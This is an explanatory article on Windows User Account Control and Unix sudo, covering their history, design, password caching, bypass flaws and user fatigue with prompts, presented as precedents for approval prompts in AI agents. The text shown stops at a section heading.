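# Windows User Account Control and sudo as precedents for approval prompts in AI agents

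## Administrator rights and why systems ask before granting them

User Account Control (UAC) and sudo control when a program may use administrator rights, which allow changes to the whole computer rather than just one user's files and settings. Sudo, which dates from about 1980, is a command on Unix-family operating systems, including Linux and macOS. It lets a permitted user run a single command as administrator, usually after typing a password. Microsoft built UAC into Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007. When a program wants administrator rights, UAC halts it and shows a dialog asking the user to approve or refuse.

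The same arrangement now appears in AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. According to Anthropic, its programming agent Claude Code reads files freely but needs a person's approval before it runs a command or edits a file, though users can switch to modes that require fewer approvals. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), people become less attentive as they answer these requests repeatedly, which also made UAC's dialogs less effective.

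### Programs run with their user's rights

A running program, or process, normally has all the rights of the person who started it. When someone logs on to Windows, the system checks the password and creates an access token, a record of who the user is and what the account may do. Every process run on the user's behalf gets a copy of the token, according to Microsoft's developer documentation. Unix uses a numeric user ID for the same purpose, and the number 0 belongs to root, the administrator account. According to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page, root's processes on traditional Unix systems bypass every permission check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, while all other processes must pass those checks.

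On Windows, an account or process with administrator rights can read and modify any part of the operating system, including other people's data, as the Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich wrote in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* (2007). Accounts and processes without them have standard user rights.

An installer for a photo editor has to create a folder under Program Files, where Windows keeps software shared by everyone on the machine, and copy its files there. Suppose an administrator double-clicks the installer on Windows XP, Vista's predecessor, which had no UAC. The installer's process receives a copy of the administrator's token. Windows checks the token against the list of accounts permitted to write to Program Files and, because administrators are on it, lets the installer proceed without notifying the user. If the file had contained malware, it would have passed the same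 check, because the token identifies the user but doesn't indicate whether the program can be trusted. The malware could then switch off the antivirus software or alter Windows itself.

If a standard user starts the same file, the process gets a token without administrator rights. Standard users may not write to Program Files, so the installation fails. Malware that tried to write there would also fail, and so would a well-meant script that tried to delete a system folder because of a typo.

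In *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*, the security engineer Jesper Johansson estimates that over 90 percent of Windows users ran with administrator rights around the time of Vista's release, so malware that reached them usually gained control of the whole machine. On Unix, the older concern was that administrators would make mistakes. Hackaday reports that sudo's creators wrote it because administrators who had switched to root found it too easy to forget that they were still root.

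Taking away administrator rights protects the machine much better than it protects the person using it. Johansson pointed out that any program a user runs can access that user's documents, whatever the program's rights. Russinovich, in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009), conceded that malware could do most of what it was written to do with standard user rights: start itself at every logon, steal or delete all the user's data, or add the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. An elevation prompt can't stop these actions because none of them requires more rights than the program already has.

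### Least privilege and elevation

The principle behind both User Account Control and sudo, least privilege, is older than either. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles for computer security. It means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights that the job requires. The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It adds that misuse of a privilege is easier to investigate when only a few programs hold it, because there are fewer to examine.

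A home user could follow the principle strictly by working as a standard user and logging on to a separate administrator account for the occasional task that needs one. Johansson rated this the safest way to run Vista, short of never using administrator rights at all. Russinovich expected most people to switch to the administrator account once and never switch back. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, addresses this problem by requiring protection to be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

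Elevation is the compromise: it gives a process administrator rights that it did not start with, while the rest of the user's session runs without them. Windows asks the user to approve the installer and, if the user agrees, launches it with a token that includes administrator rights. The installer can then create its folder in Program Files, but a web browser open at the same time still cannot write there.

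Designers can also avoid the prompt by letting standard users perform harmless tasks. Windows XP required administrator rights to change either the system time, which some security protocols depend on, or the time zone, which affects only how the clock displays the time. Russinovich describes companies that had moved their staff to standard user accounts but had to leave travelling employees as administrators just so they could change the time zone. Vista created a separate privilege for changing the time zone and granted it to standard users.

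### What a prompt can ask

A prompt can check who you are (authentication), whether you want the action (consent), and whether policy permits it (authorization). Passing one check is little evidence of passing the others. An employee may type the right password and want to install a photo editor that the company forbids. If an administrator leaves a computer unlocked over lunch, anyone who sits down at it can consent to any action.

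UAC shows different prompts to administrators and standard users. An administrator normally gets a consent prompt with yes and no buttons, because the logon password has already established who they are and membership of the administrators' group establishes what they are allowed to do. A standard user gets a credential prompt, which requires an administrator's password, PIN or biometric check. Russinovich called this over-the-shoulder elevation, after the parent or technician who leans across to type. Sudo's password prompt checks the user's identity, and a configuration file sets what that user may run. Sudo doesn't ask separately for consent, because a person who types "sudo" in front of a command has normally just chosen to run it. A UAC request often comes from a program instead, and the person has to work out what prompted it.

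Asking for a password protects better than asking for a click when a stranger is at the keyboard, but it doesn't show that the person typing has understood the request. It also gives an attacker something to steal. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* warns that malware can convincingly imitate both the consent prompt, which asks for a click, and the credential prompt, which asks for a password. Malware gains nothing when a user clicks yes on a fake consent prompt, because the prompt didn't come from Windows, but a fake credential prompt may capture a working password.

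Saltzer and Schroeder had already used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before access, to allow human judgment about whether the access is needed. In their examples, the system might hold a change to the list of who may use a file for a one-day cooling-off period, until a second person attempted the same change, or until a designated person gave a signal, which they likened to a court order. They wanted the device to provide independent judgment, and remarked that existing systems had hardly developed it. The consent prompt is a weak prescript by that standard, because the person judging the installer is usually the one who just double-clicked it and wants to get on with their task.

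### How long an approval lasts

With approval for each action, the user must answer a new prompt for every use of administrator rights. A session grant is one approval that covers later actions until it expires or someone withdraws it. Sudo gives a session grant by default. After the user enters a correct password, sudo doesn't ask for it again in that terminal for five minutes, according to the Linux manual's *sudoers_timestamp(5)* page.

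UAC approval covers a whole program rather than a single action. Windows prompts the user again for each program launched with administrator rights, but an approved program keeps those rights until it exits, and the programs it starts inherit them. A user who approves the photo editor's installer therefore approves everything the installer then does, including steps that weren't shown in any dialog.

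Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. They advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because circumstances can change after the result is stored. In their hardware example, a processor checks a program's permission once and keeps a copy in a fast register. If the file's owner then removes the user from the access list, the running program can still read the file because nothing has cleared the register. A session grant carries the same risk, and the further risk that it covers commands that did not exist when the user reviewed and approved the first one.

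Their scepticism was based on the assumption that a check uses only machine time. A processor performs its thousandth check exactly as it did its first, but a person answering dialogs cannot be expected to. Johansson gave the opposite advice for human approvals, saying that, in theory, users are more likely to consider each prompt if they see fewer of them. The case for asking every time therefore depends on whether people still read the prompts, which cannot be determined from the design alone and requires evidence about users.

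### Security boundaries

Operating system vendors undertake to defend only some of the separations within their systems. These are called security boundaries, and a way across one counts as a vulnerability. In Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* (2007), Russinovich described a security boundary as a wall that code and data cannot pass through unless a security policy authorizes it. Such a boundary separates two people's accounts on the same Windows machine, so if one person found a way to read the other's files without permission, Windows would have a security bug.

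The label matters because it affects how Microsoft responds to a reported flaw. Under its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of the month, if the flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. If the flaw doesn't meet both conditions, Microsoft by default considers it for a future version of Windows, though it reserves the right to make exceptions.

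Microsoft classes UAC as defence in depth, a category for features that help against a threat but can't reliably stop it. By default, Microsoft promises no security updates for flaws in UAC, and it pays no bounty to people who find them. Its *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* specifically excludes bypasses of the consent prompt. Such a bypass lets a program gain administrator rights without the prompt that should have appeared, which most people would probably consider a security hole.

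The exclusion follows from how UAC works. When an administrator approves an elevation, the elevated process runs in the same account as the administrator's other programs and shares files and settings with them. A program without administrator rights can therefore leave a file or setting for the elevated process to load. Russinovich wrote in 2009 that Vista's designers had wanted a real boundary here early on but dropped the goal for usability and compatibility with existing software.

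Google Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, reported in January 2026 that Microsoft stopped prioritizing fixes for UAC bypasses once UAC was no longer a security boundary. Some bypasses that show the user no prompt still worked on the latest Windows 11. Because of UAC's status, the team's researcher saw no point in reporting a theoretical bypass they had known about for years. Microsoft then designed a replacement called Administrator Protection, which it does describe as a security boundary, and asked the same researcher to look for vulnerabilities before release. The researcher found nine, including old UAC bypasses with publicly available test code, and Microsoft fixed them all.

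## sudo and its five-minute memory of a password

Sudo's five-minute memory began with a stricter version of the program. The versions that its developers published in 1985 never asked for a password. A later version from another university asked for one, then accepted further commands without asking again until the user had gone five minutes without running any.

### From Buffalo to Boulder

Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer wrote sudo around 1980 in the computer science department at SUNY Buffalo, according to the Sudo project's *A Brief History of Sudo*. Unix administrators already had a command called su, which asked for root's password and opened a root session that lasted until they exited. Sudo ran one command as root and left the session as it was. Hackaday describes it as a quick hack that joined two existing system calls, one that changes a process's user ID and one that replaces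 the process with a different program. The original release was 153 lines long.

Development continued at the University of Colorado Boulder, where Garth Snyder released an enhanced version in the summer of 1986. Snyder also co-wrote the *UNIX System Administration Handbook* (1989), which included sudo's source code. *SUMMARY : sudo program* (Belcher, 1991) collected the experiences of people who ran Sun workstations. They reported no serious problems but advised against using the code printed in the book, because a later version had fixed security bugs.

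A system administrator recalled on the blog Everything Sysadmin (2013) once not quite understanding why anyone would use sudo. At the administrator's workplace, three administrators knew the root password for 120 workstations, and users could do nothing as root, not even eject a CD-ROM. After many requests, the administrators spent a week programming a special eject command. With sudo, they could instead have edited the list of who may run which commands.

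In 1994 Todd C. Miller, who had been maintaining Boulder's copy informally, released it to the public as CU sudo. Miller still maintains the program. Quest Software employed Miller to work on it from 2010 and ended its sponsorship in February 2024.

### When the password cache appeared

Two versions of sudo appeared on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, within a week of each other in December 1985. Spencer (1985) posted one in *An alternative to 'asroot'*, and Gworek (1985) posted the other, then in use at Buffalo, in *sudo.c (do as root, if permitted to)*. Both messages contain the complete source code. Each program looks for the user's name in a list, logs the command with the date and time, and runs it as root. Neither asks for a password or checks when the user last ran a command, so anyone who sat down at a permitted user's terminal could run commands as root. The lookup also compared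 only as many letters as the user's own name had, so a user called tim could have matched a line meant for timothy.

The earliest dated description of caching is in *su Security* (LoVerso, 1987), a message from February 1987. LoVerso explained that Buffalo's version still let listed users run sudo at will once they had logged in. Boulder's version asked for a password at the first sudo command, and asked again only after five minutes without a sudo command. LoVerso, who had helped write Buffalo's version, thought Boulder's approach dealt with some problems, such as unattended terminals, but mentioned, without naming them, others that it added.

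Sudo therefore probably gained caching at Boulder between December 1985 and February 1987. Snyder's release from that period is an obvious candidate, but neither the project's history nor LoVerso's message credits it with the change, so a more exact date would be a guess.

The Sudo project later gave a reason for the time limit. On its home page in April 1999, it called the cached approval a ticket and explained that this avoided leaving a root shell open where other people could get to the keyboard. The comparison was with su, whose root session stays open until someone closes it, which can be much longer than five minutes.

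### How sudo handles one command

Suppose a company wants Alice to be able to restart the web server program nginx on a machine called web1, and to do nothing else as root. An administrator adds this line to sudo's policy file, /etc/sudoers:

`alice web1 = (root) /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx`

manpath.be's *SUDOERS(5)*, a copy of the manual for that file, gives the order of the parts as who, where, as whom and what. The arguments must match too, so Alice may restart nginx but not stop it. When Alice types "sudo systemctl restart nginx", the following happens:

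1. Unix starts sudo with root's rights, even though Alice launched it. The program file belongs to root and carries a setting called setuid, which makes Unix run a program with the rights of the file's owner. Sudo needs these rights in order to start other programs as root, but they also make bugs in sudo itself dangerous.

2. Sudo reads the policy and looks for lines that match Alice, the machine and the command. If several match, the last one applies, even when an earlier one is more specific.

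3. Sudo works out whether Alice has to authenticate. The policy can waive the password, and root never needs one. Otherwise, sudo looks for a timestamp record, the entry in which it stored when Alice last authenticated or ran a sudo command in this terminal session.

4. If sudo finds no valid record, it asks for a password. By default this is Alice's own password, whereas su asks for root's, as the manual page *sudoers(5)* notes. The company can therefore let several people act as root without sharing the root password, and can remove one of them by deleting a line.

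5. Sudo logs the attempt. By default it logs failures as well as successes, and if someone who isn't in the policy tries to run a command, it emails the administrator.

6. Sudo runs the command with a new, minimal set of environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. Some of them can change what a program does, so passing on all of Alice's would give her a way to influence a process running as root.

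The policy check happens every time, whether or not Alice has just typed a password. The protection it gives depends on the rules, and a narrow rule can allow far more than its author intended. Gworek's manual for the 1985 version warned that a user allowed to run even one program with a shell escape (a way to open a command line from inside the program) can run anything as root. Many text editors have shell escapes. Current versions of sudo have a NOEXEC tag that can stop some programs from launching others, though it doesn't work on every system.

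Wildcards cause similar trouble. The manual gives the example of a rule that lets operators display any file whose path begins with /var/log/messages, using an asterisk for the rest. Because the asterisk also matches spaces, an operator can add a second file to the command and display /etc/shadow, where Linux keeps users' encrypted passwords. A password prompt would not prevent this, because the operator is a permitted user typing the correct password.

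### The timestamp record

After a correct password, sudo writes a timestamp record to a file that only root can change. According to the Linux manual, the default kind of record includes:

- the ID of the user whose password sudo checked
- the ID of the terminal session
- the start time of the session leader, the process that opened the session, which is usually the shell where the user types commands
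- the device number of the terminal
- the time of the last sudo command, taken where possible from a monotonic clock, which never moves backwards

When Alice runs another command, sudo looks for a record that matches her current session. If it finds one, it skips the password as long as this is true:

*current time − stored time < timeout*

Each use of sudo replaces the stored time with the current time, so the five minutes run from Alice's last sudo command rather than from when she entered her password. If she keeps using sudo before the time runs out, she doesn't have to enter the password again. The table shows twenty minutes of her work with a five-minute timeout.

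| Time | Terminal | Stored time | Time elapsed | Password needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A | none | – | yes |
| 10:04 | A | 10:00 | 4 minutes | no |
| 10:08 | A | 10:04 | 4 minutes | no |
| 10:12 | A | 10:08 | 4 minutes | no |
| 10:13 | B | none | – | yes |
| 10:18 | A | 10:12 | 6 minutes | yes |

Alice last typed her password in terminal A at 10:00, but sudo accepts her command there at 10:12 without a password because she ran another sudo command at 10:08. When she opens terminal B at 10:13 and uses sudo, it prompts for her password because terminal A's record doesn't apply there. Typing her password in B doesn't renew A's record, so sudo prompts her again in A at 10:18.

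The test doesn't limit the total time that one password entry can cover. If Alice ran a sudo command every four minutes from nine to five, she would type her password once all day. Running "sudo -v" would have the same effect, because it renews the record without running a command. The five-minute limit applies only to idle time. It suits the threat that LoVerso mentioned, a terminal whose user has walked away, but does little about a program that stays active in the session.

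Closing a laptop doesn't normally stop the countdown, because where the system allows it, sudo uses a clock that keeps running while the machine is asleep.

### Longer, shorter and wider grants

An administrator can change which sessions share a record. The default type, tty, keeps a separate record for each terminal. With the global type, a single record covers all of a user's sessions, so the password Alice entered in terminal A would also have counted in terminal B.

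The third type, ppid, ties the record to the parent process, the one that launched sudo. Delinea's *Set the Type of Time Stamp Record*, which documents the company's counterpart to sudo, explains that commands typed into the same shell share a record, but a shell script that calls sudo has to authenticate separately because the script is then the parent process. This is stricter than the default, which lets a script in the same terminal use the record that the user's own command created.

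The timeout also varies by system. Sudo's developers set it to five minutes, but the manual for Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, gives a default of 15 minutes. With that setting, Alice's command at 10:18 would have run without a password prompt, and her record would have stayed valid until 10:33.

A timeout of zero makes sudo require a password for every command. The Sudo project's *CHANGES since sudo 1.2* credits the idea to Larry Auton and Navjot Singh, who worked at AT&T's research laboratories. BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling administrator access, reported in 2013 that many of its highly secure customers already used this setting. That is some evidence that organisations will tolerate entering a password each time, though BeyondTrust didn't measure whether the customers' staff paid more attention to what they approved.

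Users can end a grant early with "sudo -k", which disables the record so that the next command needs a password, or "sudo -K", which removes the user's cached credentials entirely, according to the manual page *SUDO(8)*. On its 1999 home page, the Sudo project suggested putting such a command in the file that runs at logout. Users still have to remember to set this up, or to type the command when they finish.

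The NOPASSWD tag lets a policy waive the password for particular commands. If the administrator adds it to Alice's line, she can restart nginx without a password, while her other permitted commands still need one. An earlier, cruder option removed sudo's password prompt altogether. The release notes describe it as "really just a hack" for people who didn't want to be bothered by the prompt.

The cache and NOPASSWD both reduce password prompts, but they differ in scope and duration. A valid cache record covers every command that the policy allows, for a few minutes in one terminal. NOPASSWD covers only the commands that an administrator has named, but it applies in every session and never expires. NOPASSWD is arguably safer for restarting nginx, because Alice can do so without opening a period in which her other root commands run unprompted. If an administrator applies the tag to all commands,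 as some do for convenience, any program that Alice runs can become root at any time without a password.

### What a recent password doesn't show

A valid record shows that someone typed the right password in this session and that sudo has run in it recently, but it contains nothing about the next command.

Suppose Alice may run anything as root on her own computer. At 10:00 she types her password to install an update. At 10:03, in the same terminal, she starts a downloaded script that sets up a programming project. If the script contains a sudo command, sudo finds the record from 10:00 and runs the command as root without a prompt. Alice approved the update, but she may not know that the script uses sudo.

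Sudo's lack of a consent prompt makes sense when the person typed the command, but here the script supplied it. An AI agent working in that terminal could also supply commands that it chose after Alice typed her password.

Malware can exploit this too. Glexia, a security company, describes how malicious code can watch for a recent sudo timestamp and run commands as root without learning the password. Some malware has also changed sudo's policy so that one timestamp works in every terminal. Changing the policy requires root access, so this makes it easier for an attacker who has already gained root once to gain it again.

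The sudoers policy still limits the damage. On web1, where Alice may only restart nginx, the same script could do nothing else as root. On a personal computer, the main user can usually run any command through sudo, so the script could do much more while the cache lasts.

### Flaws in the cache and their repairs

Early versions of sudo kept an empty file for each user and used the file's modification time as the time of that user's last sudo command. Most of the fields later added to the record exist because someone found a case where sudo accepted a record it should have ignored.

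In April 1995 Paul Makeev reported to a Linux security mailing list that sudo still accepted commands without a password after the user had logged out and back in. Buehler (1995), in *Re: SUDO bug*, replied that this was a feature. Sudo only compared a file's date with the current time, so logging out made no difference. Buehler thought the risks were minor and well worth the convenience, but had cut the timeout to two minutes. The list's moderator found the behaviour strange enough to bring to people's attention.

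A single file per user also meant that a password typed in one terminal worked in all of them. A post on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, pointed out that a second person logged in to the same account could "piggy-back" on the first person's password for five minutes. Version 1.4.0 had added an option to keep a separate record for each terminal, which is now the default.

Unix reuses terminal names, so separating terminals by name was not enough. If Alice logged out, someone who had got into her account without knowing her password might open a new session, get the same terminal name and inherit her record. Sudo's developers responded by storing more about the session: details of the terminal device in version 1.7.3, the session ID in 1.8.6p7 and the start time of the session leader in 1.8.22. According to the Linux manual, the start time prevents reuse after logout "in most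 cases". On some systems, sudo cannot easily get a process's start time.

Auton and Singh, who had suggested the zero timeout, also noticed that some Unix systems let users transfer ownership of their files to root. A user could create a file with a false date and transfer it to root, and sudo would accept it as a genuine record. Sudo now ignores implausible dates and rejects records from a directory that other users could have tampered with.

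According to BeyondTrust, the researcher Marco Schoepl found in 2013 that a user could get past sudo's password prompt by resetting the computer's clock. Sudo compared a stored time with a clock that people could change, so setting the clock back far enough made an old record look recent. On systems that have a monotonic clock, sudo now uses that instead, so changing the displayed date and time no longer affects the check.

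These repairs made the record much better at identifying the session and the time. None was meant to link the password to a particular command, so the downloaded script in Alice's terminal still works as well as it would have in 1995.

### sudo-rs

Sudo is written in C, where programming mistakes can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. Because sudo starts with root privileges, such a mistake can give the attacker control of the whole machine. Sudo-rs is a rewrite in Rust, which is designed to prevent most of these mistakes.

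Ubuntu, one of the most popular Linux distributions, made sudo-rs its default in version 25.10, released in October 2025. Prossimo, a project that promotes memory-safe software, described this in *sudo-rs Headed to Ubuntu* as a trial run for version 26.04, which it expected tens of millions of people to install and which Ubuntu supports until 2031. Sudo-rs remained the default in 26.04. In May 2026, a month after that release, Simon Johnsson (2026), in *Unseed and demote sudo as sudo-rs is the default provider*, asked Ubuntu to move Miller's sudo out of its main collection of packages for version 26.10. Ubuntu Discourse's *Adopting sudo-rs By Default in Ubuntu 25.10* had promised that the original sudo would remain available to people who needed it.

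Sudo-rs also remembers passwords, but it gives administrators less choice about how. The Trifecta Tech Foundation's *Memory-safe sudo to become the default in Ubuntu* explains that the sudo-rs maintainers deliberately leave out features with very few users. One user reported in Ubuntu Discourse's *Sudo-rs is now default for Questing Quokka* that sudo-rs rejected a timeout of −1, which in the original sudo stops a record from expiring while the computer stays on. Sudo-rs also uses only tty records. According to Johnsson (2026), in *sudoers-rs nolonger seems to support timestamp_type*, its developers don't plan to allow the global type. Without that type, nobody can accidentally let one password open every terminal. However, supporting only tty records also removes ppid, the setting that makes scripts authenticate separately.

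Rust guards against memory errors, but it didn't prevent a logic error in the sudo-rs cache. Some organisations configure sudo to ask for the password of the account that the command will run as, rather than the user's own. With that setting, sudo-rs stored the wrong user ID in the record, as It's FOSS's *Ubuntu's Rust Transition Hits Another Bump as sudo-rs Security Vulnerabilities Show Up* explains. A user who had typed the password for one account could then run commands as another permitted account without knowing its password. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.10, and in *USN-7867-1*, Ubuntu told users to install the update.

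## Windows Vista: how User Account Control worked and why users resented it

Sudo gives administrator rights to people who ask for them, one command at a time. When Microsoft designed User Account Control for Windows Vista, most Windows users had those rights from the moment they logged on, and many of their programs wouldn't run without them.

### Software that expected an administrator

Windows XP's setup wizard made every account it created an administrator, according to Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*. *Is Windows Vista too protective?* (Bott, 2005) describes XP's accounts without administrator rights as so limited that they were practically unusable. To install software, people using them had to log on to a different account or use Run As, which starts a single program under another account.

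The pattern continued after XP. In October 2008, Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of developing the core of Windows, reported in *User Account Control* that about 75 percent of machines outside companies had a single account with full administrator rights.

Programmers therefore had little reason to notice when their software used rights it didn't need. *Windows Vista Application Development Requirements for User Account Control Compatibility* (Allen, 2007) described programs that refused to start for anyone but an administrator, although nothing they did required administrator rights. Microsoft's own Calculator had the same fault in XP. It stored the choice between standard and scientific layouts as a setting for the whole computer, so a user needed administrator rights to change it. Vista moved the setting into each user's own profile.

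People ran as administrators because programs failed otherwise, and programmers wrote software that needed administrator rights because their customers had them. Microsoft could change the accounts, but it couldn't rewrite other developers' software.

### What Microsoft wanted

Fathi gave two reasons for UAC: software didn't work for every type of account, and users didn't know when a program was changing the system. According to Johansson, the main aim was to get more people running as standard users, which would force developers to write programs that worked without administrator rights. Users would then see fewer prompts and might start to question the ones that remained.

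According to Johansson, UAC's main purpose was not to stop malware, but Microsoft had contributed to this misunderstanding by presenting UAC in its *Windows Vista Security Guide* as the primary technology for defending against malware.

The plan depended on developers fixing their software before users learned to click through the prompts. Prompts would be most frequent at the start, when most programs still expected administrator rights, so users would form their habits then. Once they had stopped reading the dialogs, a later drop in prompts might not make them start again.

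### Two tokens for one person

When an administrator logs on to Vista, Windows creates two access tokens. One carries the account's full rights. The other is a filtered copy that keeps only five minor privileges, such as shutting down the computer and changing the time zone. Windows starts the desktop with the filtered token, and programs that the user opens from the desktop inherit it. Windows uses the full token only when the user approves an elevation.

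The filtered token still lists the user as a member of the administrators' group, but marks the membership "deny only", so Windows can use it to refuse access but not to grant it. Russinovich explained that if Microsoft had deleted the entry instead, the filtered token could have opened some files that the full token couldn't. This would happen if a file's permissions denied access to administrators but allowed it to another group that the user belonged to, because the denial would no longer apply.

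Both tokens belong to the same person, which created another problem. Windows had traditionally separated programs by account, so malware running with the filtered token could have inserted its code into an elevated program belonging to the same user. Vista therefore gives every process an integrity level:

| Integrity level | Typical processes |
|---|---|
| Low | Internet Explorer in Protected Mode, which limits what a hijacked browser can change |
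| Medium | Ordinary programs |
| High | Elevated programs |
| System | Windows services |

Windows compares these levels before it checks the usual permissions. By default, a process can't modify anything at a higher level, even if the permissions would allow it. It also can't read the memory of a higher-level process, which might contain passwords, though it can still read files its user has permission to read.

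A related feature stops programs from sending most kinds of message to the windows of a process with higher privileges. Without it, malware could have waited for the user to open an elevated program and then controlled it with simulated clicks and keystrokes.

### Redirected files and settings

Some old programs tried to save their data in Program Files, where standard users can't write. Vista redirected these writes to a private folder in the user's profile and supplied the private copy when the program looked for the file again. It did the same for settings that programs tried to store in protected parts of the registry, the Windows settings database. Asking users to elevate these programs would have produced many more prompts and given the programs rights they didn't need.

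Allen illustrates this with two sales representatives who share a computer. Syed saves a spreadsheet in a folder under Program Files, and his program reports success. When Stuart logs on, he can't find the file in that folder, because Windows put it in Syed's profile. If someone later updates the shared copy, Windows still gives Syed his private one, so he could go on reading old figures without knowing it.

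Microsoft limited redirection to older 32-bit programs running without elevation, and it did not redirect executable files. If it had, a program that updated itself could have left each user with a private version that an administrator's updater couldn't detect. Microsoft called redirection a short-term fix and told developers not to rely on it.

It was a sensible way to avoid prompts, but it also reduced the pressure on developers to fix badly written programs, because users had no reason to complain if those programs kept working without a dialog.

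### One installation, from double-click to elevated process

Suppose the administrator who installed the photo editor on Windows XP double-clicks the same installer on Vista. Before starting it, Windows checks whether it needs administrator rights. Developers of newer programs declare this in the manifest, a short block of text built into the file. Windows also checks a database of known older programs. If an older 32-bit program has no declaration, Windows looks for signs that it is an installer, such as "setup" or "install" in the file name, or byte sequences that common installation tools leave in the file.

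The photo editor's installer passes one of these tests, so Windows does not start it normally and returns an error code meaning that the installer requires elevation. The desktop then passes the request to the Application Information Service, a background service with system rights. The service checks the request again, along with any rules the user's company has set, and starts Consent.exe.

Consent.exe takes a picture of the screen and fades it. It then switches to the secure desktop, a separate screen that ordinary programs can't draw on or click, and displays the faded picture with the dialog on top. The picture looks to the user like their own desktop.

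Earlier test versions showed the dialog on the normal desktop. Microsoft moved it to the secure desktop in Beta 2 because malware could tamper with the information users relied on. Microsoft's *User Account Control* security notes explain that malware could also hide the real mouse pointer and draw a false one elsewhere, so that someone aiming at another button would click Allow. The secure desktop protects the real dialog from such tricks but doesn't prevent malware from drawing a fake dialog on the normal desktop. Cautious users can make Windows require Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which malware can't intercept, before they enter a password.

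The dialog's heading and colour depend on what Windows can establish about the file, according to Microsoft's *What do the colors in the elevation dialog mean?*:

| Heading | Colour | What Windows has established |
|---|---|---|
| Windows needs your permission to continue | Blue-green | The program is part of Windows |
| A program needs your permission to continue | Grey | Another publisher has digitally signed the program |
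| An unidentified program wants access to your computer | Yellow | Windows can't confirm the program's identity |
| This program has been blocked | Red | Windows won't run the program |

If the photo editor's publisher has signed the installer, the dialog shows the program's icon, description and publisher, with buttons labelled Continue and Cancel. A Details button shows the command Windows will run. If the installer is unsigned, the dialog shows only a generic icon, the file name and the words "Unidentified Publisher".

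If the user clicks Cancel, the desktop receives an "access denied" error and the installer never starts. If the user clicks Continue, the service launches the installer with the full token at high integrity. A standard user would see the same information in a credential prompt, unless the company had configured Windows to refuse all such requests automatically.

Vista had no equivalent of sudo's five-minute grace period, during which users are not prompted again. Allen told developers that even a user who left a protected settings page and came back would have to approve it a second time. Developers could not mark a program to elevate silently.

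### What the dialog left out

The user has to decide whether to allow an action, but the dialog identifies only the program. It doesn't show whether the photo editor's installer will copy a few files, add a driver or turn off the firewall. Windows couldn't have reliably listed the program's actions because, as Russinovich pointed out, an elevated program goes on to load other files, read data and communicate with other processes. The dialog also gives no reason for the request.

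A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the publisher is honest or competent. A missing signature was even harder to interpret, because harmless software often lacked one. In Microsoft's *Warning message when you try to install a.NET Framework 1.0 Service Pack*, the "unidentified program" was one of Microsoft's own security updates. The dialog told people to choose Cancel if they didn't recognise the program or its purpose, and Allow if they trusted it because they knew its origin or had used it before.

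Removing a program could also produce a misleading warning. Windows keeps a copy of some installation packages for later removal and trims that copy to save disk space. Microsoft's *UAC prompt from unidentified publisher appears when uninstalling MSIs on Windows Vista* explains that the trimming invalidates the signature. A user could install a program from a named publisher and later, when removing it, see a warning that it came from an unidentified one.

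Some programs launched their components through a Windows tool called Rundll32, so the prompt named "Windows host process (Rundll32)" instead of the program that had made the request. Allen acknowledged that users couldn't tell from this whether it was safe to continue, and advised developers to stop launching components this way.

### Complaints before the release

Reviewers had begun to complain long before Vista went on sale. In April 2006, Schneier's *Microsoft Vista's Endless Security Warnings* quoted at length the reviewer Paul Thurrott, who supported the principle behind User Account Control but called it the most annoying feature Microsoft had ever added to a product. Thurrott had installed Firefox and then tried to delete two icons left on the desktop. Windows displayed one dialog to report that he lacked permission and another to request it.

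Schneier, a security specialist, argued that people who see too many warnings stop reading them and click automatically, so they miss the ones that matter. In his view, a warning helps only users who can make an intelligent decision about it. Otherwise it mainly protects Microsoft, which can point out that the user gave permission. Coding Horror's *Windows Vista* similarly predicted that users would come to treat all the dialogs as one big button they had to click to get work done.

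Naraine (2006) reported in *Can Microsoft Make Vista Less Annoying?* that Andrew Jaquith, an analyst at the Yankee Group, found an early test version "far too chatty and annoying for everyday use". Opening simple control panels required approval. Jaquith also cited early reports that Microsoft's own Money program and antivirus software from Symantec and McAfee were incompatible with UAC.

Steve Hiskey, who led the UAC team, agreed that there were "simply too many elevations". In *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1*, he explained that the team had expected many prompts while people set up a computer, then far fewer after a few days. Before release, Microsoft searched Windows for prompts it could remove. For example, it let standard users fetch and install critical updates, and it made the network setting that didn't require elevation the default.

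Michael Howard defended UAC in Microsoft's *UAC BS* (2007). He reported seeing about two prompts a day and described an acquaintance who complained of getting them at every logon. Vista suppresses elevation prompts at logon, so the acquaintance couldn't have seen them there. This is only one conversation, but it suggests how UAC's reputation from the test versions could have carried over to the finished product.

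Johansson also said that much of the advice to turn UAC off, from people who had tried the final version, was based on the first few weeks of use, when users install programs and change settings far more often than they do later. Some shops were already selling computers with UAC disabled, so their customers never reached the later period, when prompts were less frequent.

### Apple's bodyguard

Apple first aired its television ad "Security" in the United States on 5 February 2007, according to MacRumors' *New 'Security' Get-a-Mac Ad Targets Vista* (2007). In the ad, a man representing a PC tries to talk to a man representing a Mac, but a Secret Service-style bodyguard interrupts every exchange to ask "Cancel or allow?" The man representing the PC explains that if he turned the bodyguard off, he would get no warnings at all.

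In *Windows Vista Diary*, Wolfe (2007) thought Apple's campaign was unfair to PC users but that this advertisement showed a real problem. UAC's dialogs appeared so often that most people ignored them, and they offered the same two choices whether the danger was serious or trivial. Wolfe also thought the argument about UAC had distracted people from better security work in Vista, including a stronger firewall and disk encryption.

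### Three kinds of complaint

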